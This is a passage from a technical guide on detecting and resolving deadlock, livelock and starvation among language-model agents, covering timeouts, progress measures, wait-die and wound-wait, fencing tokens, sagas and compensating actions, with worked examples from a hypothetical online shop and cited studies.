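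An agent can be stuck without getting its own probe back. If a payments agent is waiting for the checkout file, its probe enters the circle of deadlocked agents, goes round once and stops at the coding agent, because that agent has already passed it on. Once the coding agent detects that it is deadlocked, it has to tell the payments agent.

Each search sends at most one probe for each ordered pair of agents, or 12 probes for four agents and 9,900 for a hundred. The usual number is much lower, because most agents wait for only a few others. An agent can save more probes by starting a search only after waiting for a fixed time.

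When an agent can continue once any one of several others answers, a probe that returns to its sender does not prove deadlock. For this case, Chandy and colleagues use queries that require replies. A waiting agent forwards the query to everyone it is waiting for and replies only when all of them have replied. If the same query reaches it again by another route, it replies at once. A working agent never replies. If the agent that started the search gets a reply from everyone it asked, it is deadlocked.

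In the paper's example, agent 1 is waiting for either agent 2 or agent 3. Agents 2 and 4 end up waiting for each other, so agent 2 can reply. Agent 3 has received what it needed and gone back to work, so it doesn't reply. Agent 1 therefore never declares a deadlock, which is correct because agent 3 may still unblock it.

With language-model agents, the software that runs the agent should handle probes, since the model may be busy reasoning for several minutes. That software also needs an accurate list of whom the agent is waiting for, and Chandy and colleagues warn that the method may fail without one. This requirement is probably the method's weakest point for language-model agents, because an agent that has asked a colleague a question in a chat channel may be waiting for the answer without any lock manager having a record of it.

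### Slow or dead

Suppose the release agent is waiting for the reviewer, which has been reading the same change for 50 minutes. There is no cycle, because the reviewer isn't waiting for anyone. Chandy and colleagues assume that a running program will eventually answer, because deciding whether it will amounts to solving the halting problem, which no general method can do. A search for cycles also misses crashed agents. The agents in Lin's account that crashed while holding a lock were not waiting for anything, so they could not have been part of a cycle.

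A designer can set a timeout after which the system treats an unresponsive agent as dead. This is only a guess, because a very slow agent and a dead one look the same from outside. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows that this ambiguity can prevent agreement. In its model, each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all of them must settle on the same value. The network eventually delivers every message but may take any length of time, the processes have no clocks, and one process may stop without warning. No deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision under these conditions.

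The proof first shows that some starting position leaves both outcomes possible. If every starting position fixed the outcome, one could take a position that leads to 0 and change one process's value at a time until reaching a position that leads to 1. At some step, two positions would differ only in one process's value but lead to different decisions. But if that process is dead from the beginning, the others cannot tell the two positions apart, so they must decide the same thing in both.

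The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order of messages can keep both outcomes possible forever. Otherwise, the decision would at some point depend on when one process took one particular step. If that process stopped responding, the others could not tell whether it had taken the step, and they could not safely wait to find out. The endless run can occur even when every process keeps working and receives all its messages, because the possibility of a crash is enough to rule out a guarantee that they will decide.

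Fischer and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out agreement in practice, but it does mean that a designer has to assume something about timing or accept a weaker guarantee, such as finishing with probability 1. A designer who sets a 40-minute timeout assumes that no healthy review takes longer. Since that assumption will sometimes be wrong, an alarm should trigger a check on the reviewer, because the timeout alone doesn't prove that the reviewer is dead.

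### Setting the timeout

The right timeout depends on how much agents' working times vary when the system hasn't stalled. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) mentions teams in which one agent finishes in two minutes and another takes twenty.

Suppose the shop's logs show that half of healthy reviews finish within 5 minutes and 84% within 10. If the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, which is a common pattern for task durations, each doubling of the timeout beyond 5 minutes adds one standard deviation. With 200 reviews a day and one crash a day, the results are as follows:

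| Timeout | Healthy reviews that set off the alarm | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16% | 32 | 3% |
| 20 minutes | 2.3% | 4.6 | 18% |
| 40 minutes | 0.13% | 0.27 | 79% |
| 80 minutes | 0.003% | 0.006 | 99% |

A longer timeout also lengthens the delay when the reviewer really has crashed. Suppose each false alarm throws away the review so far and each crash holds up a release for the full timeout. The daily loss is then about 327 minutes with a 10-minute timeout, 111 with 20, 51 with 40 and 81 with 80, so 40 minutes is the best of the four. If crashes were ten times as common, a 20-minute timeout would lose less time than a 40-minute one.

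A common rule sets the limit at the average plus three standard deviations, which gives a false alarm about once in 740 cases if the times follow a normal distribution. Here the rule sets the limit at 21 minutes, and about one review in 55 causes a false alarm because a few reviews take much longer than the rest.

Designers who would rather not assume a distribution for review times can set the limit at the longest healthy review on record. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next healthy review exceeds the longest of *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1). With 999 reviews in the log, that is one in a thousand. A new model or a larger repository makes the old log a poor guide. An hour-long security scan needs its own limit.

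The software that runs an agent can also send a regular signal to confirm that its process is alive. This catches a crashed machine within seconds, but the signal continues even when the model is repeating the same reasoning without making progress.

### Activity without progress

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, where agents flooded a system of limited capacity, only about one request in 20,500 succeeded. A monitor that measured activity would have shown an extremely busy system, so an operator can learn almost nothing about the number of jobs done from the number of requests. The low success rate doesn't prove that jobs were getting through more slowly than the system allowed, since most requests must fail when many agents keep asking for limited capacity.

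To detect livelock, a designer needs a progress measure, a number that improves only as the task gets closer to completion. For a release, it could be the number of requirements that the current version fails to meet, counting both failed tests and open objections from the reviewer. Let *m*ₜ be that number after step *t*, and let *b*ₜ be the lowest value reached so far. The alarm goes off if *b*ₜ has not fallen during the last *K* steps:

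*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋ₖ

In the shop's livelock over delivery addresses, a test fails whenever the reviewer's check is in place, and the reviewer has an open objection whenever the check is missing. The measure is 1 in both cases, so the alarm goes off after *K* steps. If the measure counted only failed tests, it would alternate between 1 and 0. An alarm that compared each value with the previous one would then register an improvement every second step and never go off. Comparing each value with the best so far avoids this.

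When a reviewer finds a real new flaw, it adds a requirement, which makes the measure worse for a good reason. The designer can restart the count when this happens but should limit the number of restarts. Otherwise, a reviewer that keeps inventing objections will never trigger the alarm.

*On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, 2026) describes a working stall detector. A language-model planner directed three agents, each with some of the clues to a logic puzzle about four houses. The detector counted consecutive rounds without progress. The planner had to make a new plan when the count reached one threshold, and the run ended if it reached a second, higher one.

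When the three agents were ordinary logic programs, the run made progress in only 5 rounds and stopped after 31, because the planner kept asking similar questions that produced nothing new. When the agents were language models, they solved the puzzle in 48 rounds with one style of prompt and 40 with another. They made progress in only 13 and 14 of those rounds, respectively, so a very low limit on rounds without progress could have stopped a run that was going to succeed. The language models also ruled out possibilities without justification from their own clues, 4 times in one run and 12 in the other, which may have helped them avoid stalling. This was a single puzzle, so it is weak evidence of how often planners stall in general.

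Their detector counted any change in the shared memory as progress. This works for a puzzle in which agents only cross off possibilities, but it would fail in the shop. Each time the coding agent removed the address check, the detector would count the change to the code as progress and reset its counter to zero.

### Recognising a state that comes back

A detector can find some livelocks faster by looking for shared states that recur. After each step, it computes a fingerprint of the files, the test results and the open objections, and compares it with earlier ones. The fingerprint has to leave out anything that always changes, such as times and commit numbers. In the shop, the code returns to an earlier state the first time the coding agent removes the check.

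If the fingerprint covered everything that affects the agents, including their memories, and they always made the same choice in the same state, a repeated fingerprint would prove they would loop forever. Language-model agents remember earlier rounds and choose partly at random, so a repeat is only evidence of a loop. An agent may also have a good reason to undo a change once.

*TIDE* (2026) handles this by separating a return to an earlier state from a loop, which it counts only when an agent goes through the same cycle twice in a row. In the shop, removing the check once does not count as a loop, but adding it back and removing it again does. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) measures how often a short pattern of actions matches the one two positions earlier. This catches two agents taking turns undoing each other's work but misses a loop through three states.

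Agents can also easily evade exact fingerprints by accident. No state recurs when the reviewer words its check differently each time, or when Müller's robots dodge one another in new ways. The progress measure is slower but catches these cases, so a system needs both.

### Why a limit on each agent misses the loop

Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps an agent may take. Suppose the limit is 20 steps per assignment. The coding agent takes six steps to read the failed test, open the file, delete the check, run the tests, save the change and report back. The reviewer takes four to read the change, notice the missing check, restore it and report back. Each assignment ends normally, and the step count resets for the next one. After 100 exchanges, the two agents have taken 1,000 steps, but neither has used more than six of its 20 steps on any assignment, so the limit never stops them.

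A rule that checks whether one agent is repeating itself would also miss this loop. The coding tool OpenHands, for example, treats an agent as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times in a row. The coding agent never meets that condition, because five other steps separate each deletion from the next. To catch the loop, the system has to count how many times the change passes between agents. A limit of 20 hand-offs would have stopped the loop after 100 steps.

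Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such gaps in the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Fourteen of these were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. They point out that a limit on an inner agent does not cover an outer loop that keeps calling it. An Nvidia virtual assistant responded to every empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output." and trying again, with no limit on retries.

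Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the analysis looked for missing limits and excluded loops that depend only on the agents' behaviour. For example, it cannot predict that a reviewer and a coding agent will disagree about delivery addresses. However, it takes little effort and finds some faults before anyone runs the system.

### The longest wait

Detecting starvation requires tracking how long the oldest unanswered request has been waiting, because an average wait can hide it. Suppose the staging server has handled 400 short jobs with an average wait of one minute, while the reviewer's scan has been waiting for two days. The average for completed jobs is still one minute because it excludes the scan. Even with the scan included, the average is only about eight minutes.

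The waiting time for a retried request has to start at the first attempt. If each attempt counts as a new request, the oldest request is never more than a few seconds old, even if the agent has been trying for days.

Another useful measure is the number of later requests served before the oldest waiting one. If the scan has waited for two hours and 90 later jobs have used the server, the scan is starving. If nobody has used the server in that time, the likely cause is a deadlock or a dead agent. As with timeouts, any threshold for this count is a guess, since the scan might have been next.

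### How common loops are

The best-known count, MAST (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), classified failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Repeating steps already done made up 15.7% of the failures, the most of any of its 14 categories, and failing to recognise when to stop made up another 12.4%. These are shares of recorded failures, so the share of runs that contained a loop may be different. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave quite differently.

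The systems in MAST also shared a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own context. The 15.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of step repetition among agents that belong to different companies.

A later study of single agents, *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call and got exactly the same result. The small model Qwen3-8B did this in 29.0% of coding tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when it worked from summaries of earlier steps. The model repeated its latest call 48.8% of the time when the record of that call was removed, and 3.3% of the time when the record was kept. A detector should therefore keep its own log, because an agent that has lost part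 of its history can't be relied on to notice that it is repeating itself.

Studies disagree on whether loops predict failure. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used the MAST categories, found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Different definitions may partly explain the disagreement. An agent that reruns a test after changing the code repeats a step but learns something new, and the rule in *DeLoop* would not count this as a loop.

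Stricter rules give fewer alarms. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flagged agents that made the same tool call three turns in a row, which happened in 12.4% of one model's runs. It also flagged reasoning that shared more than 75% of its wording with the previous turn, which caught an agent that kept saying it was giving up. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) starts counting only at the third occurrence of the same action in the same state, and treats the count as a sign that the agent may need help.

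Such a weak signal can trigger a closer look. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a rule that takes little compute flags a possible stall, and a language model then reads a digest that includes the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. The model is instructed to favour leaving the agent alone if there is any sign of progress. The listed signs include changing failures, which could mislead the model in the shop, where a failed test and a reviewer's objection keep replacing each other. The model would judge better if its digest included the progress measure.

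### Planting known stalls

If a detector has never raised an alarm, the designer can check whether it works by causing stalls on purpose in a copy of the system. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes MAS-FIRE, a tool that plants 15 kinds of fault in multi-agent systems by changing prompts, rewriting responses or redirecting messages. The faults include messages that go round in circles and floods of messages. MAS-FIRE measures how well the agents cope, but the same methods can test a detector.

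Each planted stall needs a harmless case that looks similar, because a detector that always raises the alarm would catch every stall. For the shop, the tests could include these:

| Stall | How to plant it | Harmless case that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Two agents each take one lock and ask for the other's | The same two waits at different times, with delayed reports |
| Dead agent | Stop the reviewer's process during a review | A healthy review that takes 30 minutes |
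| Livelock | Give the reviewer a rule that breaks a required test | One change that an agent undoes for a good reason |
| Starvation | Keep sending short jobs while a long one waits | A long queue that serves everyone in turn |
| Lost message | Delete one reply between two agents | A reply that arrives late |

A lost message leaves little trace. Anthropic notes that when a message router drops an event, the system can fail silently without crashing. If the waiting agent never made a formal request, a cycle search will find nothing, and only a timeout or the progress measure will catch the fault.

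Deadlock tests should use simple scripts in place of the language models, because a real agent might give up its lock after a few turns, and the detector would then appear to have missed a deadlock that no longer existed. Livelock tests should use the real models, since their behaviour creates the loop.

When testing a detector with planted deadlocks, the designer should record whether each one triggers an alarm and how long the alarm takes. A few successes prove little, because it takes 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of planted deadlocks. This result applies only to the kinds of deadlock tested, and planted deadlocks are probably easier to detect than those that arise on their own.

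## Making one agent give way and undoing its work

To end a deadlock, at least one agent usually has to release something it holds, and it can lose its work as a result. Database designers call this agent the victim. Choosing a victim is fairly easy if the worst result is repeated work, but much harder if the agent has already changed something outside the system.

### Choosing the victim

*Two Phase Locking*, a chapter from a 1987 textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, recommends restarting the agent whose restart would be least disruptive. This depends on how much work the agent would lose, how many changes the system would have to reverse, how much work the agent has left, and how many circles of waiting agents include it. An agent that has nearly finished is a poor choice, because it will soon release everything it holds if another agent gives way.

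Suppose the shop's coding agent is in two circles, one with the test agent and one with the payments agent:

| Agent | Work so far | Work left | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 |
| Test agent | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Payments agent | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 |

Restarting the coding agent would break both circular waits but waste 45 minutes of work. Restarting the other two agents would also break both and waste only 26 minutes in total.

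A partial restart may waste even less work. If the system saves each agent's state before every lock request, the victim can return to the point just before it took the lock that the others need. If the coding agent locked the checkout file ten minutes ago and both other agents want it, going back ten minutes breaks both circles. A partial restart saves more for language-model agents than for ordinary programs because, as *CoAgent* points out, a full restart is much more wasteful for them. The agent also needs a note explaining why it went back, or it may immediately take the same lock again.

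Always restarting the agent that would lose the least work can starve it, meaning that it never gets to finish. The test agent's jobs are short, so it would be restarted nearly every time. *Two Phase Locking* suggests counting each task's restarts and exempting any task that reaches a limit, unless every task in the circle has reached it. Strict priorities cause the same problem. It makes sense for an urgent security repair to go ahead of a new feature, but if such repairs keep arriving, the feature never gets finished.

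All the agents that detect a deadlock have to choose the same victim, the agent that will give way. When agents search for deadlocks by sending probes, all the agents in a circle may discover the deadlock independently. If they all release their locks and start again together, they can recreate it. To avoid this, each probe can carry the highest task number on its path so far, and only the agent with the highest number in the circle gives way.

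Choosing victims well won't help much if there is too much competition for locks. In a section of the chapter, Tay attributes collapse mainly to time spent waiting for locks. Restarts can be as low as 1–2% of throughput when the collapse happens. If *N* tasks run at once and each locks *k* of *D* items, throughput starts to fall when *k*²*N*/*D* reaches about 1.5. Ten agents that each lock six of 200 files give 1.8, which is over the limit. Splitting each task into two that lock three files each gives 0.9, even with 20 tasks running. The formula assumes exclusive locks spread evenly over the files. Real agents concentrate on a few popular files, so they will reach the limit sooner.

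### Wait-die and wound-wait

A system can use the age of each agent's task to decide which agent gives way, without cost estimates or a wait-for graph. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis proposed two versions of this rule in *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems* (2009), a reprint of their 1978 paper. Every task gets a timestamp when it starts, so a lower timestamp means an older task. When an agent asks for a lock that another agent holds, the system compares their timestamps.

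Suppose the agent with timestamp 20 holds the checkout file:

| Who asks for the file | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 10 (older) | Agent 10 waits | Agent 20 restarts and agent 10 takes the file |
| Agent 30 (younger) | Agent 30 restarts | Agent 30 waits |

The names describe what the requesting agent does. Under wait-die it either waits or "dies", and under wound-wait it either "wounds" the holder or waits. Under both schemes, only the younger of the two agents ever restarts.

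Neither rule allows a circle of waiting agents. Under wait-die, an agent waits only for younger agents, so timestamps rise along every arrow in the wait-for graph. As with numbered resources, following the arrows can never lead back to the start. Under wound-wait, an agent waits only for older agents, so timestamps fall along every arrow and the same argument applies.

Suppose agent 10 has the checkout file, agent 20 has the staging server and agent 30 has the test accounts. Agent 10 asks for the server, agent 20 asks for the accounts, and agent 30 asks for the file. Without a rule, this is a deadlock. Under wait-die, agents 10 and 20 wait, but agent 30 is younger than agent 10, which holds the file, so agent 30 restarts and releases the accounts. Agent 20 takes them and finishes, and then agent 10 can use the server. Under wound-wait, agent 10's request immediately restarts agent 20. Agent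 10 takes the server and finishes, and then agent 30 gets the file.

Both rules restart some agents needlessly. If agent 10 has the file and isn't waiting for anything, agent 30 could safely wait for it, but wait-die restarts agent 30 anyway.

A restarted task has to keep its original timestamp. If agent 30 got a new one at each restart, it would become the youngest agent again and could lose every time. If it keeps the number 30, every later task is younger. Emory University's *Preventing deadlock with timestamps* explains that the task eventually becomes the oldest and completes. This works only if older tasks finish, so a system that uses either rule still needs timeouts for dead agents.

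*Two Phase Locking* shows that agents can keep restarting forever without deadlocking if restarts change their priorities. In its example, each restart gives an agent the highest priority so far, and an agent restarts if it asks for something held by an agent with higher priority. Suppose the coding agent has the file, the test agent has the server, and the test agent has higher priority. The coding agent asks for the server, so it restarts with a new top priority and takes the file again. The test agent then asks for the file and has to restart, and the two can continue taking turns.

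Each task has to have its own timestamp, because agents may run for months. If the reviewer kept the timestamp from the day it was installed, it would win every dispute with agents installed later.

For language-model agents, the two rules waste work in different ways. Suppose agent 10 holds the file for an hour, and agent 30 needs five minutes of work before it asks for the file. If agent 30 retries immediately, wait-die can restart it about 12 times in that hour, whereas under wound-wait it would wait for the file. A system using wait-die can avoid most of these restarts by delaying the retry until the file is free.

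Wound-wait can interrupt an agent at any moment, including halfway through an edit or a minute before it finishes. Wait-die restarts an agent only when it asks for a lock, so it cannot restart one that already has every lock it needs. If an agent sends no emails until it has all its locks, wait-die will never restart it after it has sent one. This makes wait-die the better choice for agents whose actions have effects outside the system, even if it causes more restarts.

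### Stopping an agent that has lost its lock

Suppose the lock manager gives the coding agent a 30-minute lock on the payment settings, and the agent spends 40 minutes reasoning. After 30 minutes, the lock manager gives the lock to the payments agent, which changes the settings. The coding agent then overwrites those changes with its own version, because nothing in its context shows that it has lost the lock. Checking the lock before saving makes this less likely, but the lock can still expire between the check and the save.

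Numbered permits, also known as fencing tokens, close the gap:

1. The lock manager gives the coding agent permit 33.
2. The lock expires, and the lock manager gives the payments agent permit 34.
3. The payments agent saves its change with permit 34. The settings store records 34 as the highest number it has received.
4. The coding agent tries to save with permit 33, and the store rejects the change.

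The coding agent can still overwrite the settings if it saves before the payments agent does. The store has not yet received permit 34, so it accepts permit 33, and the payments agent may already have read the settings that this save replaces. The lock manager can prevent this by registering permit 34 with the store before handing over the lock.

The software that runs the agent should attach the permit to each write, because a language model might copy the number wrongly or look up the latest one and use that. The method also works only if the receiver checks the number. Outside email services and banks have no record of the shop's locks, so agents have to reach them through a gateway that does the check. The gateway cannot take back a request it has already sent on.

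### Reversing finished steps

If an agent has worked on a private copy, the system can undo its work by deleting the copy. If the agent has changed something shared but nobody has used the change, the system can restore the previous version. Otherwise, the system needs a compensating action, which reverses the effect of an earlier one.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced a systematic way to use compensating actions. It dealt with database tasks that hold locks for hours, delaying other tasks and causing many deadlocks. In one analysis the paper cites, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of items each task uses, so doubling the items makes deadlock sixteen times as frequent.

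Their solution is to divide a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which releases its locks when it finishes. Every step except the last has a compensating action *C*. The system guarantees that one of two things will happen. Either all the steps finish, or the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

so that it reverses every finished step, starting with the latest. They call such a task a saga.

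A sale of lamps at the online shop might have these steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set aside 200 lamps | Return 200 lamps to general stock |
| 2 | Lower their price | Restore the price |
| 3 | Put a banner on the site | Remove the banner |
| 4 | Email customers | None |

If step 3 fails, the system undoes the earlier steps in reverse order, restoring the price and then returning the lamps. Returning the lamps first would put cut-price lamps into general stock.

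A compensating action undoes an agent's own change while keeping changes others have made since. Suppose the shop had 1,000 lamps and set aside 200, leaving 800. Customers then buy 50 from general stock, leaving 750. Adding back the 200 gives the correct total of 950, whereas restoring the old figure of 1,000 would overstate the stock by 50. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about airline seats, where cancelling a reservation has to allow for other passengers who have booked in the meantime.

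The email comes last because the last step needs no compensating action. Only one irreversible step can come last, so if the shop must also pay for advertising, either the payment or the email has to happen earlier. Undoing the other steps after that could leave customers with an email about a sale that doesn't exist, so it is usually better to keep retrying the remaining steps until they succeed. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. A language-model agent may make different choices on a second attempt, so the system should save the price and the wording of the email before the first irreversible step.

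Sagas shorten locks but give up some protection, because other agents can see and use the results of a step before the whole task succeeds. If a reporting agent has used the sale price in a forecast, restoring the original price won't correct the forecast. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, since undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others acting at the same time.

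The system also needs an accurate record of what to undo. *SagaLLM* (2025), a framework for planning with several agents, saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning so that it can reverse a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. The runtime in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* makes each task's outside calls one at a time and waits for each to finish. If the task fails, the runtime compensates for the calls in reverse order. This makes the order of the calls certain, but an agent cannot save time by making two slow calls at once.

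Compensating actions can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that these actions have their own permissions and dependencies. If the reviewer must approve every change to the live site, removing the banner needs approval too, and an absent reviewer can stall the recovery. To prevent this, the designer can have the reviewer approve the compensating action together with the original step.

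### Emails, payments and unclear outcomes

A second email can correct one already sent, but it cannot undo what recipients have already read. A refund returns a customer's money but may not cover the overdraft fee that the payment caused. The shop can reduce the number of such cases by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, as long as it usually detects stalls within that time. *CoAgent* goes further and blocks irreversible actions until earlier agents finish. When the system has to choose a victim, an agent that has already sent something should be among the last considered.

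It isn't always clear whether an action happened. If the payments agent asks a bank to transfer £500 and gets an error, the bank may have rejected the request, or it may have made the transfer but the reply was lost. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* stresses that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. Retrying could pay the £500 twice, and reversing a payment that never happened could take £500 from a recipient who never received it.

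If the bank supports it, the agent can attach a unique number to the request and reuse that number for every retry. The bank can then recognise a repeat and return the original result. Saving the number only on the shop's side doesn't stop the bank from treating a retry as a new request. If the bank doesn't support this, the agent has to look up the transfer before it does anything else.

### Testing automatic recovery

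Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, tested a system that handles recovery outside the language model. RAC records every tool call. When a call fails, it first retries if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it runs compensating actions to undo the finished calls, starting with those that depend on others. It then reports the outcome to the agent, which can decide what to do next.

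RAC needs a list of which tool reverses which. A developer can specify the pairs, the maker of a tool can include them in its description, or RAC can use a language model to predict them, as it did in most of the tests.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed all three attempts, both with and without instructions about recovery. *SagaLLM* succeeded in one of three attempts and RAC in two. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four versions failed every time, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination. The stronger model therefore did not remove the problem, although three attempts per version are too few to show that it made things worse.

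RAC's clearest advantage was in a set of customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. The benchmark counted a run as successful if the agent either solved the problem or correctly handed it over without leaving side effects. RAC succeeded in 99% of runs and *SagaLLM* in 100%, compared with 45% for the ordinary agent. But RAC completed the task in 99% of runs, while *SagaLLM* did so in 2% and the ordinary agent in 1%. RAC used about 176,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 for *SagaLLM*.

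Recovery can also become a livelock. In a scheduling task where a machine had permanently broken down, *SagaLLM* kept making new plans. With no limit on tokens or planning rounds, it went through ten rounds, used five million tokens and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up. Recovery attempts therefore need a limit, just as ordinary attempts do.

The comparison with *SagaLLM* needs some caution. Perera and colleagues, of the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart, had to modify *SagaLLM*'s published code to get it to run. They also gave each system only three attempts at each problem.

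More seriously, RAC assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a way to undo the tool's actions. In the lamp sale, RAC would skip the email and could report that it had undone everything. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification. For the shop, it is safer to treat a tool as irreversible if nobody has specified how to reverse its effects, until someone confirms that it only reads information.

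### Breaking up a livelock

Agents in a livelock aren't waiting for anything, so taking away a lock may not help. The way to end the livelock depends on why the agents keep interfering with each other.

In some livelocks, each agent's attempt cancels the other's. Paxos, a well-known procedure for getting several computers to agree on one value, can behave this way. A proposer must first get a majority of the computers to promise to ignore lower-numbered proposals. Only then does it ask them to accept its value. Two proposers can interrupt each other indefinitely:

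1. Proposer A gets promises for proposal 1.
2. Before A can finish, proposer B gets promises for proposal 2.
3. The computers reject proposal 1, so A gets promises for proposal 3.
4. The computers reject proposal 2, so B gets promises for proposal 4.

The usual remedy is to let only one proposer, the leader, make proposals. If the leader seems to have crashed, another takes over. If the first leader is in fact still running, there are briefly two leaders, and the interruptions can start again and delay agreement. Even then, Paxos never settles on two different values. Once a majority has accepted a value, any new proposer that collects promises from a majority must reach at least one computer that accepted it, because two majorities always overlap. The proposer then has to propose that value instead of its own.

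Without a leader, agents can wait for random periods before trying again. Suppose two agents collide and each picks one of two time slots at random. They choose the same slot half the time. If they collide again, they pick from four slots, and then from eight. The chance of three more collisions in a row is

1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64

Doubling the number of slots is useful because the agents don't need to know how many others are trying. With 30 agents and eight slots, on average fewer than one agent has a slot to itself, but with 32 slots, about 12 agents do.

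The slots have to be at least as long as the action that causes the collision. If a job takes five minutes and each agent picks from eight five-minute slots, an agent that picks the last slot waits 35 minutes before it starts. The software should choose the slots with a random-number generator, since two copies of one model may well pick the same number when prompted for a random one.

Random delays can also starve an agent. Suppose one agent has just succeeded and picks its next delay from two slots, while the other has collided repeatedly and picks from eight. Out of 16 equally likely outcomes, the
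unlucky agent goes first in only 1, the recent winner goes first in 13, and they collide in 2. Giving priority to the older task avoids this.

None of these methods would end the shop's dispute over delivery addresses. If the coding agent and the reviewer both wait for random periods, they will keep adding and removing the check, only more slowly. A leader could end the loop by deciding whether the check stays, though that decision may not be safe. Until a leader decides, the system can stop both agents from changing that part of the file.

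### Fixed and learned rules for robots

The same choice arises when two warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle and one has to back out. A designer can write a rule for which one does, or train the robots by trial and error.

Müller compared fixed rules with learned behaviour in simulations, using several grid layouts and a separate model of a production site. The robots learned by reinforcement, in which a program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. Learned behaviour did better in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained with shared information but then acted separately. Fixed rules remained competitive in simpler or roomier layouts because they needed less computing power.

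This result is reasonable, because a simple rule can't account for everything in a crowded aisle. A robot that always gives way to robots with older tasks may back into a third robot, while a trained robot may have learned to wait at the previous junction. But training doesn't provide a proof like the one for wait-die. Müller also concludes that learned methods must be carefully adapted to each use, so a warehouse that changes its layout may need to train and test its robots again.

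The results are weak evidence about language-model agents in a software project, which have had no training on that project's conflicts. The shop could start with wait-die and try a learned rule for choosing victims only if restarts wasted a lot of work. The rule could choose among the permitted victims, while a fixed limit on restarts protected each task from starvation.

### Ending a deadlock over a refusal

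An agent may get stuck because it correctly refuses a demand. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, studied this in a simulated sales conversation. A team of agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to arrange a meeting with an executive at an investment fund. By the third message, the executive demanded that they use a link to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agents' rules forbade this, so they declined, and the conversation deadlocked.

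The recovery system used a simple rule that flagged a deadlock if the executive's message contained the link and the agents had not repeated it. The system then cut the agents' conversation history from a median of 4,789 characters to 76 and sent a fixed message of 394 characters. The executive agreed to the meeting in 5 of 5 runs with this system and 0 of 5 without it.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the method than the gap between 5 and 0 suggests. The executive was a program with published rules for accepting a message, and Nakatsu and Wang wrote the fixed message to satisfy those rules. In the runs without recovery, the system stopped as soon as it detected the deadlock, so the agents had no chance to escape it.

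The experiment also provides no evidence that clearing the history helped, because clearing it could not have changed the result. The fixed message would have been the same either way, the executive's own memory stayed intact, and the run ended with the executive's reply. Clearing the history might help an agent that has to write its own next message, but nobody tested this.

Another set of five runs came closer to such a test by asking the model to write the recovery message. All five messages failed an automatic check, so the system sent the fixed message instead, although a second language model had approved four of them. The check was stricter than the executive's actual rules, so some of the rejected messages might have worked. The model's instructions also left out one of the required points.

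Nakatsu and Wang work for the companies AO and OrbLabs, and the sales pitch was based on a real vendor's. They describe the experiment as a test with a known solution and warn that five runs per version is a small number. Still, it suggests a useful approach to refusals, because the recovery system left the refusal in place and changed the proposal. The agents got the meeting without signing the agreement because the executive's rules contained an exception for a certain kind of offer. A designer who knows of such an exception can write the message in advance, which requires no model calls.

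### Settling everyone at once

Some deadlocks can be resolved without making any agent give way. Suppose bank A owes bank B 100, B owes bank C 100, and C owes A 100, and none has any money in its central bank account. If the banks must pay one at a time, each has to wait for the payment it is due. Bankers call this gridlock, although it is also a deadlock in the ordinary sense.

If the system settles all three payments at the same moment, each bank receives 100 and pays 100. Every account ends at zero, and every debt disappears. A short loan has the same effect. The central bank lends 100 to A, which pays B. B then pays C, C pays A, and A repays the loan.

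Real queues contain many payments, some of which can't settle. An algorithm by the economists Bech and Soramäki finds those that can, provided that each bank's payments must go out in the order they joined its queue:

1. Add up what each bank's balance would be if every queued payment settled at once.
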